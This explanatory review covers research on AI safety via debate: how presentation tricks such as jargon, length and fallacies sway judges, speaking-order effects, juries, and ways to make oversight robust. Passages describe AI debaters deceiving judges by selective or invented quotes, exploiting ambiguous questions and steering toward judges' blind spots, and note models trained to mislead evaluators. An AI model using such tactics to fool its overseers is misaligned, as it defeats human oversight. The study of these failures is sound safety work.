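A judge who can't tell which side's accusation is correct may rely on presentation, such as which argument is longer, sounds more technical or comes first. These features don't make an answer true, so a liar can use them as easily as an honest debater can.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such features affect people who judge AI-written debates. The Brown University team, separate from the one that ran the quiz experiment, used four short detective stories about a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent character whom readers had suspected most.

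Both debaters described the case, then argued, then rebutted each other, for a total of six speeches. The judges never saw the story. They read one debate, chose a side and earned an extra 50 cents if that side had accused the real culprit.

For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68 debates. In each manipulated debate, they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways. The rewritten side was telling the truth half of the time. The table shows how far each type of change moved the 369 judges' verdicts towards the rewritten side.

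| Manipulation | What changed in the text | Shift (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The debater made one early point the reference for everything else and kept returning to it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | The reasoning relied on an error such as a straw man or a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Ordinary facts appeared in legal or forensic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
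| Length | The debater added a second reason, with facts and an explanation | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect of the four manipulations is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but none is significant alone. Only 72 to 76 people judged each kind of manipulated debate, so each interval runs from slightly below zero to about 20 points. The data also can't show that any one manipulation works better than the others.

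### What the 8.6 points measure

The 8.6 points are in effect half the difference between two groups of judges. The first speaker won 66.9% of judges when the researchers had manipulated that speaker's text, and 49.7% when they had manipulated the second speaker's. Moving the manipulation from one side to the other changed about one verdict in six.

In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, which is not between these figures as one would expect. Compared with these debates, manipulating the first speaker's text gained that speaker nothing, while manipulating the second speaker's text gained the second speaker 21 points. The first speaker may already have had most of the votes that style could win. Or the 72 people who judged plain debates may have happened to favour the first speaker, in which case the two effects are closer in size than they appear.

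### Why an effect that helps both sides still does harm

The manipulations didn't make judges less accurate overall. Judges were right in 51.4% of the plain debates and 51.5% of the manipulated ones, because the true and false sides received the manipulations equally often. The similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that these tactics are harmless.

But in a real debate, nothing ensures that both sides use manipulations equally. An honest debater who wins 60% of plain debates would win only about 51% if the liar alone used a manipulation of this strength. The honest debater could make up the difference by using the same manipulation, but would then have to defend a true answer with fallacies and needless jargon.

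The effect also matters for training, because a system rewarded for winning will learn whatever wins. In this experiment, style counted for more than truth. In the manipulated debates, the side whose text the researchers had altered won 58.6% of the time, while the side that was right about who was guilty won 51.5%.

Accuracy of about 51% is close to guessing, so these judges had little besides style to judge by. Unlike the New York judges, they couldn't question the debaters or demand quotes. Style probably matters less when judges have better evidence, but this experiment can't show how much less.

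### Debates chosen because they worked

Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge each manipulated debate before any person did. They kept the debate only if at least one model switched from its verdict on the plain version to the manipulated side, and no model switched the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. Another AI judge also had to give both sides at least 27 out of 30 for quality, which would have removed clumsy attempts.

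So 8.6 points is roughly what a liar could achieve by writing several drafts, testing them on AI stand-ins for the judge and using one that worked, not the effect of jargon or fallacies in a typical debate. An AI debater could easily do this, and training against a model of the judge would do much the same on a larger scale.

The debates that passed the filter moved about 25% of the AI verdicts on average. This doesn't show that AI judges are easier to sway than people, because the filter guaranteed that at least one model in six would switch.

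The researchers also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so an honest debater never got to point out a straw man or restate jargon in plain words, which is the opponent's job in a debate. Liu and colleagues suggest that presentation can influence judges even when the other side can respond, though in their debates the other side could respond only to the accusation, not to how it was presented.

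The result for length is hard to interpret because the longer text contained a second genuine reason, and a judge who prefers two reasons to one isn't necessarily making a mistake. The addition was also only a few sentences, much shorter than the long arguments in which a liar can hide an error.

The 95% intervals account for chance in who took part, but not in which stories were chosen. The study used only four stories, and another four might have given a noticeably different figure. The team also excluded 29 people for reading too fast, a rule that was not in its original plan. This probably made little difference, because the combined result was so clear.

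### Speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. If speaking order caused this difference, it mattered more than any of the four manipulations.

Liu and colleagues' design does not isolate the effect of speaking order, though they say it does. The true side always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and always second in the briefcase and trophy stories. Comparing the two orders therefore also means comparing different stories, and the second pair may have been harder.

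Other figures from the study suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Readers of the website where the stories appeared voted on whether each suspect was guilty. The next table compares their votes with the verdicts of the debate judges who explained their decisions.

| Story | True side spoke | Readers' votes on the culprit that said "guilty" | Debate judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
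| Quarterback | First | 82% | 72% |
| Trophy | Second | 88% | 51% |
| Necklace | First | 58% | 66% |
| Briefcase | Second | 66% | 29% |

Readers of the full stories found the trophy thief at least as obvious as the culprit in the quarterback story, and the briefcase thief at least as obvious as the necklace thief. Debate judges did much worse on the trophy and the briefcase. The debates contained only selected facts, so they could have been harder than the stories. But the six AI models, judging the plain debates, were right 5 out of 12 times when the true side spoke first and 8 out of 12 when it spoke second, so there is no sign that the texts made the true side easier to identify in the debates where it spoke first.

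Speaking first probably helped debaters persuade human judges, though four stories are too few to tell by how much. Researchers would have to run every debate in both orders to find out.

### Noticing the manipulation

When asked after choosing a side, 55% of judges who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed biased argument. But 49% of those who had read a plain debate said the same, so most of these reports are weak evidence that judges had detected manipulation. Only 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also identified the kind of manipulation. Judges recognised extra length most often and were much worse at recognising the other three kinds.

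Judges who correctly named the biased side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have made them discount it. But the questions came after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Noticing manipulation may help people resist it, but it didn't help these judges identify which side was lying. Those who spotted the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. The manipulated side was telling the truth in half of the debates, so distrusting it didn't improve a judge's chance of being right. This is a problem for any remedy that teaches people only to recognise tactics.

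Judges who said they knew the relevant kind of bias well followed it as often as other judges did. The most confident judges were right less than half the time. People who said they were very familiar with detective stories did worse than those who weren't (42% against 58%), but the difference was barely significant and the team made many such comparisons.

### Judges who cited physical evidence

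About two-thirds of the judges explained their choice in writing. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as opportunity or suspicious behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges' attention to certain kinds of evidence might help them.

This is only a correlation, and nearly all of it comes from the necklace story, in which the thief's high heels left marks in the bedroom carpet. Judges of that story who cited physical evidence were right in 29 cases out of 34, and the rest in 4 out of 16. But someone who mentions the heel marks has usually decided that the woman in heels did it, so citing them is almost the same as giving the correct answer. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others (63% against 76%).

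Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from the manipulations. Judges who cited it sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time, at least as often as judges who gave other reasons. Those who pointed to contradictions in someone's story sided with the manipulated debater in only two of eight cases. Eight cases are too few to support a conclusion, although a person checking whether statements fit together would plausibly pay less attention to how they sound.

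### When jurors can't follow the expert

Courts have long worried about complicated evidence, because juries often have to choose between two experts they can't understand. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 mock jurors an hour-long video of a trial, with an expert witness on each side, about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had given a man cancer.

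The researchers gave the man's expert either impressive credentials, with prestigious degrees and 45 articles, or more modest ones. They also had him speak either fairly plainly or in heavy jargon. In the plain version he said that PCBs caused liver disease in animals, while in the complex one he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that both versions gave the same information. The company's expert always had impressive credentials and used jargon.

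| The man's expert | Verdicts for the man | Average estimate that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon, impressive credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, impressive credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Better credentials nearly doubled the jurors' estimate that PCBs were to blame when the expert used jargon, but made no significant difference when he spoke plainly. Cooper and colleagues conclude that people judge an argument by its content when they can, and otherwise rely on a shortcut such as the speaker's reputation.

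The jurors' estimates support this better than their verdicts do. The paper reports that the gap between 91% and 64% was highly significant (p = 0.001), but the groups had only 12 and 16 members. The percentages correspond to about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16, and the same test on those numbers gives a p of about 0.09 at best. The video also had no cross-examination, so nobody could ask the expert what he meant, and the jurors didn't discuss the case.

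In this trial, jargon made the distinguished expert more convincing than plain language did, but it seems to have made the expert with modest credentials less convincing. Two copies of one AI model have the same credentials, so a judge who can't follow their arguments has to use some other shortcut, such as length, confidence or technical vocabulary, all of which a liar can easily supply.

### What jargon does for a bad explanation

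Liu and colleagues define a bias in which people treat specialised language as a sign of rigour or expertise even when it adds nothing. Their definition draws on *The power of technical language* (Berrios, Hu and Vaid, 2025), which examined whether jargon makes misinformation more credible. In *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation*, an interview study with older adults, one participant believed a false claim linking sunscreen to breast cancer because the woman making it could list the product's chemical ingredients.

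Jargon seems to help bad explanations more than good ones. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why some sweets give off light when crushed. The circular explanation merely restated the fact, that crushing the sweets can result in visible light. Another version of it added colliding "charged leptons". People found circular explanations more satisfying with jargon than without, although the jargon made them no easier to understand. Adding jargon to full explanations made them no more or less satisfying, and replacing plain words with jargon made them less satisfying.

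When a circular explanation includes an unfamiliar term, people can tell that something is missing, but they assume the term supplies it. Even invented words such as "dryholysis" had this effect. The effect was smaller when people had to answer a question about the explanation or write one of their own.

Jones, Silas and colleagues (2021) studied explanations about Covid-19 vaccines in *The seductive allure of technical language*. They found that technical language raised people's ratings of bad explanations and lowered their ratings of good ones. Specialist knowledge may not protect people much. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, experts were no better than other people at telling good explanations from bad.

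In a debate, jargon should favour the liar, because a false answer is more likely to have a gap that needs covering. An honest debater with a complete explanation gains nothing from jargon and may be hurt by it. Liu and colleagues don't report whether jargon helped the false side more than the true one, and their sample of 75 people was very likely too small to show a difference. The honest debater can respond with a full explanation in plain language. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, such explanations still scored well above circular ones with jargon, so a judge who sees both side by side should usually prefer the honest one.

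Some people who persuade for a living avoid jargon. Stetson University's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car* (2026) describes a trial lawyer translating a police officer's testimony into ordinary language, because jurors who feel confused or incompetent stop being receptive. The lawyer had a sound point and wanted the jury to follow it, but a liar may prefer that jurors not follow the argument.

Writers of false health claims seem to use more difficult language. *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content* found that Covid-19 misinformation required about 15 years of schooling to read, compared with 11 for general content about the disease. This finding doesn't show whether the more difficult language convinced anyone.

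Other persuasion techniques can affect true and false claims differently. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) showed 5,121 people in five European countries true and false statements about climate change, with or without one of seven techniques. Overall, the techniques reduced agreement, mainly with true statements. Name-calling reduced agreement with both kinds, but appeals to authority and false choices between two options helped false statements relative to true ones.

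This result may arise partly because most Europeans already accept the true claims, which left a technique little room to increase agreement with them and plenty of room to reduce it. The statements also appeared without an opponent, so the pattern may not hold in debates. If it does, an honest debater could lose votes by copying the liar's style to keep up.

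## Can judges be trained, warned or combined so that they resist?

The simplest protection is to warn people by explaining a misleading technique before they meet it, usually with a harmless example, so that they recognise it when someone uses it to deceive them. Psychologists call this inoculation.

### Inoculation

In 2017, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker tested whether a warning could protect people from the discredited petition against the scientific consensus on climate change. Some participants first read an explanation of how campaigners use fake experts, illustrated by an old cigarette advertisement that cited thousands of doctors. The petition lowered acceptance of climate change among people who strongly favoured free markets, but not if they had read the explanation first.

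The example was about tobacco and the lie was about climate, so people had applied the lesson to a new subject. A debate judge needs protection that works across subjects, because nobody can predict what the liar will claim.

The protection fades as people forget the lesson. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 11,000 people, written and video lessons could still work after a month, while the effect of games wore off sooner. This fading matters less for debate, since whoever runs the debate can repeat the lesson just before it starts.

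A bigger worry is that warnings make people doubt everything. Suppose warned readers reject two more false headlines out of ten, but also two more true ones. They seem harder to fool if researchers count only the false headlines, but they are no better at telling true from false. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and found roughly this pattern. But when Simchon and colleagues pooled 33 experiments in 2025, they found that inoculated people got better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without becoming more suspicious in general. The larger analysis should probably count for more, but people in these experiments mostly rated separate items with no opponent present.

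A debate judge has to pick a side, so suspecting both debaters equally doesn't help the judge choose. A warning helps only if the liar uses the tactic more than the honest debater does, which is why spotting the manipulated side didn't make judges of the detective-story debates more accurate. Liu and colleagues cite research in which generic warnings about AI-generated misinformation were not enough. Warning judges about moves that an honest debater seldom needs, such as giving two meanings for one phrase under cross-examination, would probably be more useful than warning them about length or technical vocabulary.

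Some rules protect judges even when they notice nothing wrong. One example is the extra round that Michael and colleagues proposed for judges who stop too early.

### Correcting the facts or naming the trick

Schmid and Betsch ran six experiments for *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019). Participants followed a discussion in which someone argued against a position supported by science, such as vaccination. A defender of the science then corrected the facts, exposed the speaker's technique, did both or gave no reply.

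The damage to people's attitudes and to their willingness to act on the science was greatest when no one replied. Either kind of reply reduced the damage, and Schmid and Betsch found no sign that using both worked better than using one. They also did not find that replying backfired, even among groups they had expected to be resistant, such as American conservatives.

This suggests that an honest debater with a few hundred characters can choose one kind of reply and do it properly. Naming the technique takes less knowledge, because someone who can recognise five or six common ones can answer claims on subjects they have never studied.

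But a liar can also accuse an honest opponent of using a deceptive technique. An honest debater who quotes three sentences from a long story has selected them, and the liar can call that cherry picking without having read the rest. In Schmid and Betsch's experiments, only the defender of the science exposed techniques, so they didn't test what happens when both sides do it. A factual correction with a verified quote gives the judge something to check. Where a source can settle the point, the honest debater should probably quote it first and name the technique only if there is room.

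### Judges who already have an opinion

The New York judges began with no opinion about the stories. People who judge AI systems' answers will often start with an opinion, and it may be wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how debate affects such beliefs. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten subjects most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false alternative was that the country funded exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable, which sounds right to anyone who thinks no such aircraft ever flew.

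The study used 507 human judgments. Participants chose a statement, rated their confidence, then chose again after a debate or a consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, played the experts. In debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject. Two groups also discussed the debate before giving a final answer, one with other people and one with two AI models.

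| What participants did | Right before | Right after reading | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the gain in the first row is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It probably overstates how much debate helps, because that group started out worse than a coin toss, and a group that starts unusually low tends to do better the second time even if it learns little. Across all three groups that read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%, weighted by the group sizes that the percentages imply, so the true effect is probably nearer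 ten points than the first row's sixteen.

Consultancy made participants more confident but no more accurate. The debate and consultancy groups finished nine points apart, but each had 80 to 90 people, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

In Carro and colleagues' study, about four in ten judges chose the false statement even after a debate. They read a short finished transcript about a subject on which many of them were already mistaken. In human debates in New York, where judges could question the debaters and demand quotes, judges chose the false answer 16% of the time.

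Debate seems to help judges less when they hold a mistaken belief strongly. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges chosen for their mainstream or sceptical views on claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Debate beat consultancy there too, but on the Covid-19 claims, judges with mainstream views improved by about 15 points and sceptics by only about 5. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges who were less sure at the start improved by about four points more than confident ones, which fits this pattern but could be chance.

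### When research makes a wrong answer look better

A judge could also look things up. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works with 106 British freelancers. Each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first gave a probability for each of two answers. They then saw the answer from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, were told that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of the freelancers also had a list of research questions that the same model had written to help them check its answer.

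Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose when they saw it, and on average their confidence rose again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

That reasoning is partly sound. The model was right 75% of the time. Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes three in ten of its mistakes and never casts doubt on a correct answer. Finding no mistake should then raise a person's trust in the answer from 75% to 81% (0.75 / 0.925). But research exposed so few of the mistakes that confidence in wrong answers rose overall. Research still helped a little, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

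Participants finished with 74% of the questions right, or 73% if they had the model's research questions. They would have done as well by accepting every answer the model gave. Experts later reviewed the research questions for the twelve answers the model got wrong, and judged only 39% of those research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that some earlier successes in scalable oversight came from people deferring to the AI. They reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others in which people working with a chatbot beat both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On general-knowledge questions, people who exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot were right more often, and those who exchanged none did best. This fits with people answering what they knew and trusting the chatbot on the rest. Judges who do this score higher, but they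 don't catch the chatbot's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves, which are the ones that need oversight.

Recchia and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, without a full debate, using 192 people and an even older model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73%. The arguments may have helped, but people who saw them were still less accurate than the model alone.

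For debate, the obvious precaution is to keep the judge from knowing which answer the AI system would give if asked directly. This is easy in an experiment with assigned sides, but harder when a company asks its staff to check a model they use every day and generally trust.

### AI judges

Developers who can't afford enough human judges may use weaker AI models instead. In Carro and colleagues' tests of such judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

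The stronger models already had most of the facts, so a debate could add little and could still confuse them. Carro and colleagues therefore also told models beforehand to adopt either a true or a false belief about the subject. Debate then moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief, however, rose from 4% to 20%.

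A model with an assigned belief isn't much like a mistaken person. Its instructions were to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if it met strong reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. The results without assigned beliefs are easier to interpret, and they are enough to show that a debate format that helps people can hurt an AI judge.

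### Why a jury may help

If one judge is unreliable, several may do better. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors' judgments are independent (List and Pettit, 2003, *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*).

Suppose three independent jurors are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With seven such jurors, the majority would be right 71% of the time, and with 51, about 93%. But if the jurors all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time however many there are.

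A jury can also do worse than its members. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. Juries help if the jurors' errors are fairly unrelated, but voting can amplify a bias the jurors share.

Suppose jurors are right 70% of the time on three-quarters of questions, and 30% of the time on the rest, where most people share a misconception. They are still right 60% of the time overall.

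| Jury size | Right on ordinary questions | Right on blind-spot questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 7 | 87% | 13% |

If the questions come up at random, a jury of three is right 64% of the time, which is still better than a single juror. But a liar has reason to steer debates toward blind-spot questions, and if the liar can do this every time, the jury of three is easier to fool than a single juror.

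Recursion gives the liar some room to do this, because the debaters influence which sub-claim the judge finally decides. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue this at length in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), and Voudouris calls juries only a partial remedy.

### What happened when judges voted

Carro and colleagues tested voting by grouping individual judgments they had already collected. After a debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are the largest gains in the study.

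The debate accounts for most of the gains. Individual judges in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so voting added only one to four points. Three independent jurors with that accuracy should reach about 67% by voting. The gains also look bigger because the starting figures were low. Before the debate, individual judges were right slightly less than half the time, and the theorem predicts that voting makes such a group less accurate.

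The percentages are consistent with there being 72 groups. That means weighted voting beat plain voting by two groups, which is no evidence that weighting is better. Weighting might still help, because judges' confidence after a debate was somewhat informative. Those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. But weighting would also help a liar who can make judges confident in a wrong answer, and these debaters weren't trained to do that.

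Talking it over added almost nothing. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% when people discussed the debate with one another.

### Panels of AI judges

Discussion did more harm among AI judges. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and gave some a true belief about the subject and others a false one. After reading a debate, the judges exchanged arguments. When they had to reach a consensus, 54% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. The panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

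Judges in the minority were also less likely to switch sides when they were wrong than when they were right. The table shows how often they switched when no consensus was required.

| Panel | Right judge gave up the right answer | Wrong judge adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
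| 7 mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive when all the judges are alike, which would be a problem for debate. The evidence for this is weak. In one analysis that accounted for the judges' confidence, the difference between right and wrong minorities wasn't statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also note that the copies with false beliefs may have committed to them more firmly. All of these judges were AI models, so the finding isn't direct evidence about human juries.

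The mixed panels did better. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges on these panels differed in both AI model and invented background, so the experiment can't show which difference helped. Panels of seven were about as accurate as panels of three.

Even different models often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models at deciding whether an answer was correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, at three times the cost. The paper explains this with a formula. If K judges each have an error rate ε, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of the panel's error is

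ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

If three judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance of their average score is a third of a single judge's. If ρ is 0.8, it is still 87% of a single judge's, so the two extra judges help very little.

Training judges can make combining them less useful. Liu and colleagues recommend borrowing checklists from research on courtroom judges, where they made decisions more consistent from one judge to another. That consistency helps if the checklist is right, but if it has a gap, everyone who follows it will tend to miss the same things, and a vote won't correct the errors. Giving judges different checklists, or training only some of them, may be safer.

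Ideally, jurors would have different blind spots, but choosing them that way requires knowing what their blind spots are. Without that knowledge, the easiest precaution is to have jurors vote before they talk to each other. In Carro and colleagues' panels of identical judges, separate votes clearly outperformed a forced consensus.

### Planning for mistakes

A protocol could also accept that judges will sometimes be wrong and try to make their mistakes matter less. The safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by UK AISI researchers, relies on good human input. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks what would happen if people were right on all but a small fraction ε of questions and nobody knew which ones they got wrong.

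In Irving's protocol, one debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob can also choose a set of questions, up to a fraction ε of all questions, and replace the human judges' answers to them with anything he likes. If both debaters are ideal players, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any pattern of human error up to that size. A real blind spot within that limit then can't make a false claim win, because Bob can replace the mistaken answers.

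Suppose ε is 1% and Alice's argument depends on a majority of people's answers to 500 questions supporting her. Bob may then change five answers, which can't overturn a majority of 300 to 200 but can overturn one of 251 to 249. As in prover-estimator debate, some correct arguments fail because small changes can overturn them.

Bob can't list every question he would overrule, because there are far too many. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever a question would go to a human judge, a fresh copy of Cliff determines whether Bob may overrule the answer. The system tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that Bob isn't exceeding his allowance. Cliff must work out a great deal in advance for this, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

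It also matters which questions the 1% error rate covers. People might be right on 99% of the questions they normally meet, but a debate between trained AI systems might consist almost entirely of strange questions, all of which could be among the 1% that people get wrong. Measuring errors over the questions that debaters actually raise would avoid this problem, and developers can at least observe those questions. Developers would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

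Wei Dai, replying to Irving's post, objected that nobody can measure ε experimentally for many important questions, because no one has the correct answers to compare people's answers with. He also feared that Bob would always have enough room to cheat. If the limit covers all possible questions and Bob chooses after hearing the topic, Bob can overrule every answer that bears on it (all 500 in the example above) and stay far below 1%.

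Irving offered two ways to set ε. One is to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and count how often ordinary judges disagree with them. This works only where the extra effort produces better answers, and it misses any misconception that the experts share. The other is to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful for its task, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It shows how much error the protocol can guard against while staying useful, but people's real error rate could be higher.

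## Do AI debaters trained to win use the same tactics?

AI critics trained to win debates have used some of the same tactics as human liars, such as inventing errors, making up quotations and quibbling over the wording of questions. AI systems have also learned tricks that work on AI judges but would probably fail with people. Even so, training with a critic can make a system's answers more accurate, because wrong answers become harder to defend.

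### Choosing the most persuasive draft

GPT-4 had been bad at lying in the New York experiment of 2023, so an obvious next step was to make AI debaters more persuasive. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did this without retraining any models. The debater wrote up to 16 drafts of each speech, and an AI model standing in for the judge picked the one it rated most convincing. That model wasn't told which answer was correct.

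The questions came from the same story collection as in the New York study, and the judges again couldn't read the stories. In the main test with human judges, GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, played all the experts. In each of three rounds, debaters had up to 150 words and consultants up to 300, and both could use verified quotes.

The 21 human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. The best figures for AI judges were 76% in debates, 54% in consultancies and 48% with only the question and the two answers.

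AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the honest side gained more than the dishonest side, but they became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' ordinary training had already made them good at arguing for correct answers and bad at arguing for wrong ones. Choosing among many drafts then gave the dishonest consultants a chance to find deceptive approaches that worked. Human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated, which fits the debate result for AI judges.

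### How the AI liars won

Human judges chose the wrong answer 161 times out of 953. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 errors and tagged each with one or more causes. The percentages they report are consistent with 57 of the errors coming from debates and 104 from consultancies. The table compares these percentages with results from the New York experiment, where people did the arguing.

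| Cause of the wrong judgment | Debates, human experts | Debates, AI experts | Consultancies, human experts | Consultancies, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from the liar | – | – | 52% | 74% |
| Honest side used its evidence badly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Honest side did not answer the other debater | 21% | 26% | 0% | – |
| Judge was inattentive or missed a clear point | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
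| False intuition misled the judge | 29% | 5% | 24% | 3% |

The two teams defined their categories slightly differently, so only the large gaps mean much.

AI consultants won the same way human ones did, by quoting passages that seemed to support their answer and avoiding those that would disprove it. When judges asked for contrary evidence and got none, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

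The AI liars seldom won by appealing to the judge's intuition, which human liars had done more often. When judges chose the wrong answer in AI debates, it was mostly because the honest debater chose poor quotes or repeated old ones. The models also often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and the researchers had to adjust the models' instructions to reduce this.

Voting results also suggest that these liars hadn't found weaknesses that all judges share, since combining judgments wouldn't correct a mistake that every judge makes. When Khan and colleagues combined several people's judgments of the same question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

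Khan and colleagues also tested whether the arguments helped AI judges, which the New York experiment couldn't show for people. Judges did best with quotes alone, worse with quotes and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. So the arguments helped the liar more than the honest side, at least with these judges. Weaker models made up more quotes, and AI judges sometimes believed quotes that the system had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

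### When the judge has the same information

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested debate on tasks with no story to quote, such as mathematics and logic. In these tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. To find out why debates failed, the researchers read 24 that their strongest AI judge got wrong, 12 from each of two tasks.

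The first task used questions that tempt people and AI models to repeat common misconceptions. In six of the 12 failures, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. OpenAI's question-definer was meant to prevent this. In two other failures, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. Two more happened because the honest debater argued poorly. Of the last two, one resulted from the judge's faulty logic, and the other happened because judging the debate required outside facts that the judge couldn't check.

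The second task used artificial logic puzzles, in which the judge had to work out what follows from statements such as "Fae is a cat". The judge's own mistakes in logic caused 11 of the 12 failures. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use this, so the dishonest debater could win without a clever tactic.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI system argued for the answer it would have given anyway. When that answer was wrong, judges noticed much more often if a second debater argued against it. In consultancy, where the system has no opponent, it was about as convincing when wrong as when right. So sincere mistakes can mislead a judge as effectively as lies, and an opponent helps against both.

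### Training on people's approval

None of these models had learned from winning or losing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn from approval. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models on questions about stories and on programming problems. People with limited time then evaluated answers from before and after the training.

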